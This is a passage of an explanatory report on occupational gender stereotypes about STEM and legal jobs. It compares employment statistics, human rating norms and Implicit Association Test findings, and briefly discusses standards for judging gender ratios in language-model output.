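# Gender stereotypes about STEM and legal occupations: evidence from people, text and language models

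## Occupational gender stereotypes and the jobs in question

An occupational gender stereotype is a shared belief that men or women typically do a certain job, or that the job suits one sex better than the other. For example, many people expect an engineer to be a man and a secretary to be a woman. Psychologists study these expectations by asking people about them and by measuring how quickly people sort words. Computer scientists look for the same associations in written text and in language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of human writing. This report covers jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and in law. Researchers have studied stereotypes about STEM jobs far more than those about legal jobs.

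In everyday use, "stereotype" implies a mistake. *Mapping gender stereotypes*, a network analysis of beliefs about men and women, cites one definition of stereotypes as overgeneralized, rigid and exaggerated beliefs, and another of gender stereotypes as people's shared beliefs about the traits of women and men. The second, neutral definition is more useful for jobs because it doesn't assume that stereotypes are exaggerated. Researchers can use employment records to check whether people exaggerate how male engineering is.

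### Four claims about engineers

Writers often confuse four claims about engineers: that most are men, that people think most are men, that people picture a man when they read the word "engineer", and that men make better engineers. Each claim needs its own evidence. Employment statistics show who holds the jobs, but researchers have to ask people for an estimate to learn what they think the split is. What people picture depends on what comes to mind first, and a reader who knows the employment figures can still picture a man. Whether men make better engineers is a question about ability, and the answer could be no even if the other three claims were true.

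*Women's Representation in Science Predicts National Gender-Science Stereotypes* (Miller, Eagly and Linn, 2014) describes an old study in which Chambers asked nearly 5,000 American and Canadian children to draw a scientist. Only 28 of them (0.6%) drew a woman, compared with 35% in a much later American study, from 2009. The drawings are good evidence of what children picture, but they don't show how many scientists were women or whether the children thought women were bad at science. These claims are easily confused. Miller, Eagly and Linn took care to separate them in their own survey, which asked people how much they associated science with males or females and left out any question about ability or interest.

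Beliefs about occupations can also be descriptive, about who does a job, or prescriptive, about who should do it, and the two often occur together. Christa Nater, a psychologist at the University of Bern, says in Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) that stereotypes can make people who do not fit them "appear not just surprising, but unacceptable", and gives the example of a woman who excels as an aerospace engineer. A descriptive belief is enough to cause surprise, but disapproval requires a prescriptive one. The belief that men make better engineers is strictly neither, but it gives people a reason to go from believing that men do the job to believing that men should do it. Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, tested one explanation of this step, which is that prejudice arises when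 the stereotype of a group does not match the attributes a role requires.

Researchers measure these stereotypes either explicitly or implicitly. An explicit measure asks people directly, for example on a rating scale. An implicit measure infers an association from speed or other indirect behaviour. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task whose score, D, compares speed under two pairings of categories.

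Explicit and implicit measures can give different results for the same people. Sinclair, Tellhed and Björklund (2013), in *The Relation between Students’ Implicit Researcher-Gender Associations and Perceptions of a Research Career*, tested 80 students at Lund University in Sweden. On a scale from −3 (women) to 3 (men), the students placed words such as "professor" at about 0.7, clearly on the male side. On a one-category variant of the IAT, their average D was 0.02, not significantly different from zero. The sample was small and came from one university, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it is enough to rule out treating ratings and reaction times as measures of the same quantity.

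### How people get from jobs to traits

The main account of where these beliefs come from is social role theory, which the American psychologist Alice Eagly developed with colleagues. *The (Not So) Changing Man*, a study of Swedish stereotypes, explains that the theory traces the division of labour between men and women to physical differences that affect child rearing and work requiring strength. People see men and women in different roles, in daily life or in the media. They infer that those who do a kind of work have the traits it requires, and they extend those traits to the whole sex. As a result, they see men as agentic, meaning assertive, independent and ambitious, and women as communal, meaning warm and caring.

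Gender stereotypes also help maintain the job segregation that gives rise to them. Once people believe men have the traits they think a job needs, they expect men to hold that job, and both men and women choose jobs and hire accordingly. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Eagly writes that beliefs about agency and communion both follow from the segregation of roles and foster it. An older study by Cejka and Eagly, which Sinclair and colleagues cite, is consistent with beliefs fostering segregation. It found that people's beliefs about which gender-stereotypic attributes bring success in an occupation predicted how men and women were distributed across 80 occupations.

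In the United States, about four in five people in architecture and engineering jobs are men, as are nearly nine in ten mechanical engineers. A student who meets engineers or watches them on television therefore mostly sees men handling machines and solving technical problems. The student infers that men are technically inclined, so a man then seems to fit the description of an engineer better. Meeting one woman engineer does little to change this, because people can treat her as an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. Miller, Eagly and Linn describe an experiment in which 100 students who intended to major in STEM took three months of calculus from either two men or two women. The sex of the instructors had no observable effect on the students' stereotypes about mathematics. Male students outnumbered female students three to one in the course, so even students taught by women still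 saw mostly men studying mathematics.

Law is a more complicated case, because many women work in it but are unevenly spread across its occupations. US employment figures for 2025 imply that about 490,000 women work as lawyers and 400,000 as paralegals or legal assistants, compared with about 650,000 and 86,000 men. If an observer met people from these two occupations at random, about 45% of the women would be paralegals or legal assistants, compared with 12% of the men. Lawyers argue, negotiate and make decisions, while paralegals support them by preparing and organizing. By the logic of social role theory, the observer should conclude that men suit advocacy and women suit support, despite having met many women lawyers. This prediction rests only on the theory and the employment figures, so whether people actually hold such a split belief about law has to be tested separately.

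Koenig and Eagly tested social role theory on a wide range of social groups in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (2014). According to Northwestern University's *How Group Stereotypes Are Changed by Changing the Roles*, they hypothesized that people infer a group's traits from the roles in which they see its members overrepresented relative to the group's share of the population. They found that groups' stereotypes were associated with the groups' typical occupations.

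Miller, Eagly and Linn extended the test to 66 countries, using data from about 350,000 visitors to a research website. Explicit and implicit associations of science with men were both weaker in countries where women made up more of the science students, but only the explicit association was weaker where women made up more of the employed researchers. Overall gender equity did not make up for a lack of women in science. The Netherlands scored high on equity but still had strong stereotypes, because men dominated its science fields. These are correlations at one point in time among people who chose to take part, so they cannot show which way the influence runs. According to the theory, it should run both ways.

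The newest evidence, from Nater and Eagly, compares opinion polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023. In every nation and both years, respondents called men the more agentic sex and women the more communal. This seems to conflict with the theory that stereotypes follow roles, since women's paid work grew over the period. Nater responds that men still hold most of the highest-status posts, and that the women who reach the top tend to lead organizations with a communal mission, such as nonprofits and schools. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the results were known. Comparing nations is a harder test of the theory, and those results fit it better. The belief that women are communal was stronger in nations where women's jobs were more concentrated in fields such as teaching. As more women earned degrees, people also came to see the sexes as equally competent.

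The researchers also found that in nations where more women head government agencies, people saw women as more communal but no more agentic. They think this is probably because women tend to run agencies for family and children rather than finance or defence. If they are right, the kind of post women hold matters as much as the number of women in the profession, so a growing share of women lawyers would not necessarily make people see women as more assertive.

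### Who does the work

An occupation's labour share is the percentage of its workers who are women. The latest annual US figures, for 2025, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

| Occupation | People employed | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2,254,000 | 20.3% |
| Architecture and engineering (whole group) | 3,675,000 | 19.3% |
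| Civil engineers | 525,000 | 21.8% |
| Mechanical engineers | 419,000 | 11.2% |
| Mathematicians | 8,000 | not published |
| Statisticians | 50,000 | 32.8% |
| Biological scientists | 100,000 | 47.8% |
| Medical scientists | 102,000 | 55.6% |
| Lawyers | 1,146,000 | 42.9% |
| Judges, magistrates and other judicial workers | 57,000 | 50.5% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 486,000 | 82.4% |

The figures are eleven-month averages because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October 2025, and the Bureau warns against comparing them strictly with other years. It also withholds percentages for any occupation with fewer than 50,000 workers, so this source provides no US workforce share to compare with beliefs about mathematicians. There were only just enough statisticians for their percentage to be published.

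The share of women varies widely across STEM occupations. Most mechanical engineers are men, while about half of biological scientists are women. Within computing, the share of women ranges from 8.0% among network architects to 57.0% among web and digital interface designers. People's beliefs may not follow these differences. Miller, Eagly and Linn cite a study of more than 100,000 people in which biology majors reported a weaker link between science and men than physical science majors did, but showed the same link on the implicit measure. A biology student can think of biologists as mixed and still think of science as male, so the same person may answer questions about "science" and "biologists" differently.

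In law, the gender split varies by rank as well as by job. Women make up 56.0% of workers in US legal occupations overall but 42.9% of lawyers, and paralegals account for most of the difference. 2Civility's *US lawyer population grows for first time since 2020* reports a separate count by the American Bar Association (ABA), in which men were 58.36% of attorneys in 2025, down from 65.28% in 2015. The 2025 share is close to the Bureau's figure.

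Women are already the majority of entering law students. They made up 55.1% of first-year students in fall 2025, according to ABA data in the New York Daily Record (2025), and have been the majority of every first-year class since 2015, according to *The Composition of the First-Year Law School Class and Enrollment 2021-2025 Trends* (Haynes and Bodamer, 2026). At law firms, women are 52.09% of associates, the salaried lawyers below partner, but 29.55% of partners and 26.5% of equity partners, who own a share of the firm, according to NALP's *2025 Report on Diversity in U.S. Law Firms* (2025). Firms supply these numbers voluntarily, and about 230 fewer offices did so than in 2024, so small year-to-year changes mean little. The gap between associates and equity partners is far too large to be explained by this change in reporting. Some of the gap must reflect age, since many partners trained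 when fewer women studied law, but these counts cannot show how much.

In some other countries, most lawyers are women. According to Solicitors Regulation Authority figures reported in Legal Futures' *Largest law firms continue to lag behind in partnership diversity*, women made up 55% of lawyers in law firms in England and Wales in 2025, but 40% of partners and 35% of full-equity partners. LawFuel's *Most NZ Lawyers Are Women, But Most of the Equity Isn't* (2026) reports that women make up 57.5% of New Zealand's lawyers. Someone who believes that most lawyers are men is therefore right about the United States but wrong about New Zealand, where the belief may be out of date.

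### Three standards of comparison

Suppose a language model writes a hundred short stories, each about a software developer, and ten of the developers are women. Whether ten is too few depends on the standard used for comparison.

If the standard is labour share and the stories take place in the United States, about 20 women should appear. If it is parity, meaning that men and women appear equally often for every occupation, the number is 50. If it is human belief, the number should match what people expect or picture, and it has to come from research with people, such as norm data, which are average human ratings of how male or female each occupation word seems. Which standard should apply is a separate dispute, and each can serve a different purpose.

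The gap between the labour-share and parity standards depends on the job. For judges in the United States, the two are nearly equal, so a test with the word "judge" cannot distinguish a model that follows the workforce from one that balances the sexes. For lawyers they differ by seven points, and a hundred stories are too few to distinguish 43% from 50% with any confidence. The gap is much larger for paralegals, and parity would require a higher share of men than the workforce has. A model that made half its paralegals women would meet the parity standard but understate women's actual share by 32 points.

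Human belief is the hardest of the three to measure because the result depends on the method. If the Lund students' ratings were the standard for comparison, the word "professor" would count as male, but their reaction times would make it neutral. Sinclair and colleagues also asked a different group of students about society's stereotype of a researcher rather than their own views, reasoning that people find this easier to answer candidly. Estimates of the workforce, personal associations and reports of what society thinks are all human data, and a model could match one of them but not the others.

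## What people say when asked who does which job

Psychologists have often asked people directly what they believe about occupations to prepare for another experiment. For example, to test whether readers stumble over a sentence about a female plumber, a researcher first has to know how strongly those readers expect a plumber to be a man. The resulting lists of average ratings are called norm data, and the larger ones cover hundreds of words.

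### How researchers collect the ratings

Later researchers compared their results with Shinar's 1975 ratings of 129 occupations. Beggs and Doolittle (1993), in *Perceptions now and then of occupational sex typing*, asked 142 students about the same occupations and, like Shinar, found a continuum from masculine to feminine. Researchers therefore report an average for each occupation rather than sorting occupations into men's and women's work.

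Some researchers have asked people how masculine or feminine a job is, others how likely a man or a woman is to do it, and others what percentage of the people in it are women. These questions differ in meaning, since a person might think that most chefs are men without thinking that cooking is masculine. But Vestewig and Stericker (1978), in *A caveat on the use of rating scales*, collected ratings of 60 occupations on four scales, one of which asked for the percentage of each sex, and found high correlations among all four. The choice of question therefore makes little difference to how jobs rank. It does matter for checking whether people are right, because employment records contain percentages but no measure of masculinity.

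In *Norms on the gender perception of role nouns*, Misersky, Gygax and colleagues (2013) asked 1,408 students to estimate the percentages of men and women in different roles. They chose 422 English role nouns, which are words for people in a job or some other social role, and translated as many as they could into Czech, French, German, Italian, Norwegian and Slovak. The English words were rated by 281 students at the University of Sussex. Each student rated half the list on a scale from all men to all women in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers averaged the answers for each word.

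*What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* (Gygax, Garnham and Doehren, 2016) reprints the instructions given to students. They were asked for "what you think is the real proportion of men and women" and told to leave aside their views on gender equality. But they were also told to choose 100% women if they "associate" a group exclusively with women, and to answer as quickly as possible, so their answers are probably part estimate and part mental image.

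The layout of the scale had a small effect too. English-language raters gave an average of 45% women when the all-women end was on the left and 43% when it was on the right. Equal numbers of students saw each version, so the effect largely cancels out in the published averages. The English sample was mostly female (238 of 281), but that seems to have mattered little, since men and women both gave an average of 44%. A bigger limitation is that the raters were all students, with an average age of 20 in the English sample.

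These are Misersky and colleagues' results for some STEM and legal words, as the average percentage of women that raters estimated:

| Word | English raters | Lowest and highest of the seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 24% | 22% to 36% |
| Computer programmers | 26% | 14% to 28% |
| Physicists | 32% | 18% to 32% |
| Mathematicians | 32% | 22% to 37% |
| Statisticians | 32% | 30% to 39% |
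| Research scientists | 42% | 36% to 46% |
| Chemists | 46% | 30% to 46% |
| Biologists | 46% | 46% to 55% |
| Judges | 34% | 34% to 40% |
| Law professors | 38% | 30% to 48% |
| Lawyers | 41% | 40% to 46% |
| Law clerks | 41% | 40% to 71% |

The students thought women made up about a quarter of engineers but nearly half of biologists. Employment statistics show roughly the same difference between the two fields. The English figure for chemists may be too high, because in Britain "chemist" can also mean a pharmacist, and the students thought most pharmacists were women.

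In law, the raters believed that most lawyers were men and that men were an even larger majority of judges. Chance can't explain why their average estimate of women's share of lawyers was below 50%. The estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points across 136 raters, which gives a standard error of about one point. The same answer would be wrong for law firms in England and Wales, where women are now the majority.

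The list has no word for paralegals, solicitors or barristers, so it can't show whether people see advocacy as men's work and legal support as women's. The closest term is "law clerks". Raters estimated that women make up 41% of law clerks in English, but 69% in German and 71% in Norwegian, probably because the translations name different jobs. Misersky and colleagues warn about this translation problem, giving the example of "vice chancellor" and the German "Vizekanzler".

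Despite such cases, raters in different countries ranked the words in much the same order, with correlations between pairs of languages from 0.86 to 0.96. *Norms on the Gender Perception of Role Nouns: Gender Ratio Data for Chinese, Finnish, and Russian* later added ratings of the same 422 words in three more languages, collected from 291 students between 2015 and 2019.

### How close the ratings come to employment figures

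Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, checked the English ratings against the actual share of women in each role in the UK. For most words, they found the job's category in the official classification of occupations and took the share of women in that category from government employment statistics. They found figures for 290 of the 422 words. The correlation between the estimated and actual shares was 0.755.

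Official categories often fit the words poorly. The statistics had no separate figure for zoologists, only one for biological scientists and biochemists together. "Author" matched two categories, one of them for programmers and software developers, and "manager" appeared in 1,336 job descriptions. When the researchers excluded such doubtful matches, the correlation for the remaining 205 words rose to 0.849. The correlation for the doubtful matches was 0.273, probably more because of the categories than the students.

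The same problem affects the largest errors. Students overestimated the share of men by more than 50 percentage points for seven words: tailor, barber, probation officer, hunter, archivist, curator and butler. The researchers trusted the official figure only for barbers, so the other six errors may not reflect a bias towards men. The error for waiters was smaller. Students thought 45% of waiters were women, while the official figure was 75%, probably because "waiter" was once the word for a man and "waitress" the word for a woman.

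Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, so a correlation of 0.849 doesn't show that people's estimates are accurate. Suppose women hold 10%, 40% and 70% of the posts in three jobs, and people estimate 30%, 60% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every estimate is 20 points too high. Correlation is unaffected by this constant error because it depends only on how far each number is from the average of its own list. Estimates of 25%, 40% and 55% would also give a perfect correlation, and their average error would be zero, but two of the three would be off by 15 points.

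The students' errors resemble this last case. Gygax and colleagues found that the estimates for the 205 words averaged only 2 points above the actual shares, so there was almost no constant error. But the slope of the line relating estimates to actual shares was 0.48, so when the actual share of women rose by 10 points, the estimate rose by less than 5. On that line, the estimate is about 29% for a job with 10% women and about 67% for a job with 90%. If a stereotype has to be an exaggeration, most of these ratings aren't stereotypes, because the students thought jobs were less segregated than they are.

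Part of the reason is how the estimates and the official statistics were produced. A student who thinks 2% of the people in a job are women has to choose between 0% and 10%, and may avoid 0% because it is obviously false. Guesses near either end of the scale also have more room to err towards the middle, which pulls the average that way. The official statistics gave no figure for groups too small to estimate, so the researchers had to count them as zero. This hardly matters for electricians, with about 470,000 men, but the true share of women among shoemakers could have been anywhere from 0% to 43%. Leaving out such cases made the slope somewhat steeper, but the estimates for very male and very female jobs were still too moderate.

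It is also unclear how people can rank jobs by gender balance almost correctly, since few read employment statistics. They may learn it from the workers they meet. Gygax and colleagues point out that stereotypes could also influence who does which job. If people believe that women are less mathematical, girls may avoid mathematics and raters may guess that few mathematicians are women. The estimate will then match the workforce because the same belief shaped both. Cejka and Eagly's result for 80 occupations fits either explanation.

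People's estimates of who does a job are also linked to their beliefs about who would be good at it. In a study by Vervecken and others, described by Gygax and colleagues, adolescents aged 12 to 17 rated who would succeed in each of 15 occupations, from "only men" to "only women". Their answers followed the estimated proportions of men and women in those jobs. Gygax and colleagues knew of no evidence that success follows those proportions, so people can be right about who does a job and still hold an unsupported belief about who is able to do it.

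### Beliefs about science and scientists

People link science as a whole with men much more uniformly than they link the named occupations in norm data. In their 66-nation study, Miller, Eagly and Linn had people rate science on a scale from "strongly male" to "strongly female". To compare these ratings with the implicit measure, they divided each kind of score by its standard deviation, so that 0 meant no association either way and 1 meant one standard deviation towards men. The average across nations was 0.99 on the explicit measure and 0.98 on the implicit one. Nations differed little, with 90% of the explicit averages between 0.78 and 1.20. Even in Argentina and Bulgaria, where about half of science students and researchers were women, people associated science strongly with men.

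The differences between nations, though small, were related to how many women were in science. Women's share of science students accounted for 21% of the variation in explicit associations and 26% of the variation in implicit ones. Their share of employed researchers accounted for 21% of the variation in explicit associations, but implicit associations did not follow it. Miller, Eagly and Linn suggest that this is because implicit associations change only with repeated exposure, and most participants had met many more science students than researchers. To test this, they compared people with different amounts of education. As predicted, the link between women's share of science students and implicit associations was weaker among people who had never been to college, at about half the strength. The explicit links did not depend on education, which makes sense if people can adjust an explicit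 answer after learning a single fact, such as that women earn about half of US chemistry degrees.

Within nations, people's explicit and implicit scores were only weakly correlated (0.19). The two measures had almost the same average, but people who showed a strong association on one often didn't on the other. The participants were also far from typical of their countries. Their average age was 27, about half had a degree, and all had chosen this topic from a list. The researchers repeated the analysis under 36 different rules for which nations to include, and the main results mostly held. A few badly sampled countries are therefore unlikely to have produced those results, but the repeated analyses can't correct for the kind of person who visits such a website.

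Children's drawings of scientists show a larger change than the other measures. Women were almost absent from the drawings in Chambers's study but made up about a third of the scientists in the later American one. Miller, Eagly and Linn note that women's share of US chemistry bachelor's degrees rose from 19% in 1966 to 49% over roughly the same period. It is hard to tell from the drawings how many scientists children think are women, because each child draws one scientist and has to choose one sex. If every child in a class thought that 30% of scientists were women and drew the more likely sex, none of them would draw a woman. A small change in belief around 50% could then cause a large change in the drawings. Adults who read about a surgeon seem to do something similar. According to Gygax and colleagues, they assume the surgeon is a man whether the proportion of male surgeons is rather high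 or very high.

At Lund University, Sinclair and colleagues asked 67 students how well each of 77 adjectives described the general view of a typical researcher. Among the highest rated were "devoted to work", "curious", "disciplined" and "ambitious". Another 60 students then rated how well the adjectives that fitted researchers also fitted society's stereotypes of a typical man and a typical woman. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.80 for the man and 4.39 for the woman, so the students saw the researcher stereotype as slightly closer to the stereotype of men. Most of the top adjectives, however, have little to do with gender.

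Brilliance may matter more than any of these traits. In a 2015 study, Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues asked academics in 30 disciplines how much success in their field depended on it. As Cimpian and Leslie report in *Response to Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, these beliefs predicted the gender gaps in PhDs, with fewer women in disciplines whose members put more weight on brilliance. The belief that physics requires brilliance is not itself about gender, so it would discourage women only when combined with the belief that brilliance is more common in men.

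Ginther and Kahn, in *Comment on "Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines"*, disputed the finding. They added measures of test scores in each field to the analysis and concluded that the share of women depended on a field's mathematical content, while beliefs about innate ability were irrelevant. Cimpian and Leslie replied that this analysis had extreme collinearity, more than 100 times the recommended threshold, meaning that some predictors overlapped so much that their effects couldn't be reliably separated. In analyses that avoided the problem, brilliance beliefs still predicted the gaps. The reply is a good reason to distrust the conclusion that beliefs are irrelevant, but it doesn't establish that they keep women out, because a comparison of 30 disciplines at one time can't show whether the beliefs came before the gaps.

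### How the answers have changed

In *Effects of demographic, experiential, and attitudinal factors on occupational sex stereotypes*, Podsakoff and MacKenzie (1993) found that the ratings of 366 college students differed significantly from Shinar's 1975 ratings, and that women's perceptions had shifted more than men's. Twenty years later, Misersky and colleagues found no significant difference between women's and men's ratings in any of the seven languages they studied. The gap may have closed, or it may never have existed in the populations they sampled.

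Opinion polls are a better guide than students to what a whole country thinks. *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in all. In Anyaso's article for Northwestern University, Eagly says that nobody else had followed these stereotypes over many decades with representative samples. The polls asked about traits rather than occupations. Respondents judged whether each trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. The traits included communal ones such as "affectionate", agentic ones such as "ambitious", and ones related to competence such as "intelligent".

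Eagly and colleagues found that people increasingly saw women as the more communal sex, while men's perceived advantage in agency stayed the same. More people came to believe that the sexes were equally competent, and among those who did see a difference, a growing share thought women were more competent. Nater and Eagly compared polls across nations, with data up to 2023, and found similar results for competence and agency.

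These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the brilliance argument. If most people now think women are as intelligent as men, a reputation for requiring intelligence should not make a field seem unsuitable for women. Perhaps people still expect to find exceptional talent, as distinct from ordinary intelligence, mostly in men. The polls can't test this because they measured beliefs about which sex is more intelligent, not about who is more likely to be a genius. The unchanged belief about agency is easier to connect with occupations. According to Anyaso's article, most leadership roles require more agency than communion, so the belief can still count against a woman who wants to run a laboratory or a law firm.

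### Whether people answer candidly

The main objection to explicit measures is that people tend to give answers that make a good impression, a tendency called social desirability. A person who thinks women make poor engineers may not say so to a researcher, or even on an anonymous form. Explicit ratings would then show what people think they ought to believe.

Questions about who does a job should be less affected by this than questions about ability, because people can say that most engineers are men without criticizing women, and the statement is true. Misersky and colleagues asked only about actual proportions. Sinclair and colleagues went further by asking some of their students about society's views instead of the students' own.

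The answers suggest that people are willing to describe jobs as male. The Lund students rated the words for researchers as male, but their reaction times showed no implicit association between researchers and men. If they had been hiding such an association, it should have been weaker in their ratings than in their reaction times. In the 66-nation study, explicit associations were as strong as implicit ones.

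Social desirability could still explain some of the moderation in the norm data. Garnham and colleagues suggest that raters may have avoided the ends of the scale to look open-minded. Such raters would overstate the share of women in male-dominated jobs and understate it in female-dominated ones, which is the pattern in the data. Honest guessing would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. Neither affects the order of the jobs much, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

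The objection applies more strongly to the poll results on competence. Calling women less intelligent is an insult, and it has become less acceptable since 1946, so some of the apparent growth in belief in equality may reflect tact. Tact alone would not explain the other trends. The gap in communion grew, whereas it should have shrunk if respondents had simply learned to say that men and women are the same. But people may see no need for tact when they call women affectionate, because they mean it as praise.

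## Response-time tests of automatic gender associations

People can choose their answers on a rating scale, but they have much less control over whether they press a key a tenth of a second sooner or later, so psychologists also study stereotypes through response times. Most use the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which assumes that people sort words faster when the categories that share a key are already linked in their minds. Computer scientists have since adapted the test's pairing logic to language models.

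### The gender-science test, block by block

In the gender-science IAT, participants use two keys to sort words into four categories as the words appear one at a time on a screen. *What is the Implicit Gender-Science Stereotype?*, by Zitelny, Shalom and Bar-Anan, lists the words from Project Implicit, the website that also supplied the data for the 66-nation study. Male words include "father" and "uncle", and female words "daughter" and "grandma". "Physics" and "engineering" stand for science, and "history" and "philosophy" for the liberal arts.

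The test has seven blocks. The table shows them in one possible order. The block lengths come from a similar test of mathematics and the arts in Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald's 2002 paper, *Math = Male, Me = Female, Therefore Math ≠ Me*.

| Block | Left key | Right key | Words to sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | Liberal arts | 20 |
| 2 | Male | Female | 20 |
| 3 | Science or male | Liberal arts or female | 20 |
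| 4 | Science or male | Liberal arts or female | 40 |
| 5 | Liberal arts | Science | 20 |
| 6 | Liberal arts or male | Science or female | 20 |
| 7 | Liberal arts or male | Science or female | 40 |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants only learn which key to press. The test compares response times in blocks 3 and 4, where science shares a key with male, with those in blocks 6 and 7, where science shares a key with female. A participant who presses the wrong key sees an X and has to correct the mistake before going on. The website randomizes which pairing comes first, so that the order doesn't favor either pairing across participants.

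The score, D, is the difference between a person's average response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of that person's response times under both:

D = (average time with science and female together − average time with science and male together) ÷ standard deviation of all the times

Suppose a woman takes 500, 600, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds to sort four words when science and male share a key, and 600, 700, 800 and 1,100 milliseconds when science and female do. Her averages are 700 and 800, a difference of 100 milliseconds. The eight times have a standard deviation of about 207 milliseconds, so her D is 100 ÷ 207, or 0.48. A positive score means she was faster with the stereotypical pairing, and zero would mean she was equally fast with both. A real test uses far more responses, and the standard scoring rule, which Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji published in 2003,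 calculates D separately for the short and long combined blocks and averages the two.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting high scores just because they are slow. If another woman took exactly twice as long over every word, the difference would be 200 milliseconds and the standard deviation 414, so her D would still be 0.48. This mattered in *Women in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM)* (Smeding, 2012), which compared engineering students with humanities students, because a difference in general speed could otherwise have looked like a difference in stereotypes.

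D is always relative, so someone who links the liberal arts with women but science with neither sex gets a positive score, just like someone who links science with men. Smyth and Nosek (2015) warn in *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists* that the link between the arts and women is an inseparable part of this test, even though researchers usually describe the result as an association between science and men.

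### Results for mathematics and science

Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald tested 91 introductory psychology students at Yale. Both men and women responded faster when mathematics shared a key with male and the arts with female. The average score was 1.47 standard deviations from neutral, with the standard deviation measuring variation between students rather than within one student's response times. If the scores were normally distributed, about 93% of the students were on the stereotypical side.

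Men and women differed more when the researchers asked them directly than they did on the IAT. Across the project's studies, 80% of men and 45% of women said they associated mathematics with males. Some of the women may have been unwilling to give a stereotypical answer. The two measures also differed, because a woman who rated mathematics as neutral could still respond faster to the stereotypical pairings on the IAT if she associated the arts with women.

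Men who associated mathematics more strongly with males tended to like it more, relative to the arts, as measured by another IAT (correlation 0.35). Among women the correlation was −0.34. The researchers explain these correlations by a preference for consistency: a woman who links mathematics with men, and herself with women, finds it hard to link mathematics with herself. The data fit this explanation, but they acknowledge that a woman who dislikes mathematics might also come to see it as a male subject.

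Smyth and Nosek had enough data to compare scientific fields, with scores from 176,935 American visitors to Project Implicit who had at least some college education. They scaled the scores as in the 66-nation study, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation towards men.

| Field of study | Women, implicit | Women, explicit | Men, implicit | Men, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and liberal arts | 1.28 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
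| Health | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Computing | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| Biology and life sciences | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Engineering, mathematics and physical sciences | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.39 |

Women make up a much larger share of people in health and biology than in computing, engineering and the physical sciences. Explicit ratings by people in STEM follow the same pattern, with both men and women in health and biology linking science with men less strongly than those in the other fields.

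The implicit scores don't follow this pattern. Women in biology scored about the same as women in engineering and the physical sciences, and women in health scored about the same as women in computing. Men's scores hardly varied across the four STEM groups. Among people working in science, women physicians had the strongest implicit associations of any group of women, although about half of new physicians are women.

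Women's implicit scores varied with how much they cared about science. Being knowledgeable about science was extremely important to 66% of the women in biology and 57% of those in engineering and the physical sciences, compared with 42% in health and 34% in computing. But when Smyth and Nosek took these answers into account, the difference in implicit scores between women in the first two fields and those in the last two shrank by only about a fifth.

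These results fit poorly with social role theory, and they seem to conflict with the comparison of 66 nations, in which implicit associations were weaker where a larger share of science students were women. Smyth and Nosek suspect that once people see themselves as scientists, that identity affects their associations more than what they see around them. They also suspect that this effect didn't show up in the national comparison because people weren't separated by how much they identified with science.

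They also found little sign that years in a field change implicit associations. Within each field, 22-year-olds scored about the same as 18-year-olds, except among men in biology, where the older students had stronger associations. This is weak evidence about change because the comparison used different people at each age.

In France, students need several years of intensive mathematics and physics to enter an engineering school, so women at these schools have already shown a commitment to STEM. Smeding first gave 55 students an IAT that contrasted mathematics with language. The average D was −0.13 for women in engineering, 0.37 for men in engineering, 0.41 for women in the humanities and 0.27 for men in the humanities. With only 13 women in the engineering group, their average can't be distinguished from zero.

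A second study, of 201 students, contrasted rationality with emotionality. Women in engineering again had the lowest average, this time 0.38, while the other groups' averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. Women engineers can therefore appear to have no stereotype or a clear one, depending on the categories the researcher chooses.

### Results for job titles

Most of this research is about academic subjects. Fewer IATs use occupations, but Levinson and Young (2011) made one about judges and paralegals for *Implicit Gender Bias in the Legal Profession*.

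White and White (2006), in *Implicit and Explicit Occupational Gender Stereotypes*, studied engineers, accountants and elementary school teachers because people rate engineers as masculine, teachers as feminine and accountants as somewhere in between. Results from the Implicit Association Test (IAT) agreed with the ratings for engineers and teachers, but accountants came out as more masculine on the IAT than in the ratings. This difference led them to question reports that stereotypes about such jobs are fading.

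That conclusion is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. People may adjust their ratings after remembering women accountants they know, which they have no time to do while sorting words. The ratings would then be a better measure of what people believe, while the IAT would be a better measure of what comes to mind first. An IAT also compares one job with another, so a job in the middle of the range will seem more masculine next to teachers than next to engineers.

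Experiments about doctors and nurses show how much people's automatic associations can differ from their beliefs. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, participants judged a man and a woman, such as Jonathan and Elizabeth, before and after learning which of them was the doctor. Beforehand, participants treated the two equally in their explicit answers, but their implicit responses followed the usual proportions of men and women in the jobs. After learning that Elizabeth was the doctor and Jonathan the nurse, they changed their explicit answers to match, but their implicit responses still followed the proportions. Since participants knew Elizabeth's job, their implicit responses can't have measured what they believed about her.

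### Reading times

Psychologists can also detect gender expectations by timing people as they read. For example, a reader who pictures a man after reading "The engineer put down the phone" has to revise that picture when the next sentence is "She had already found the fault", and this takes time.

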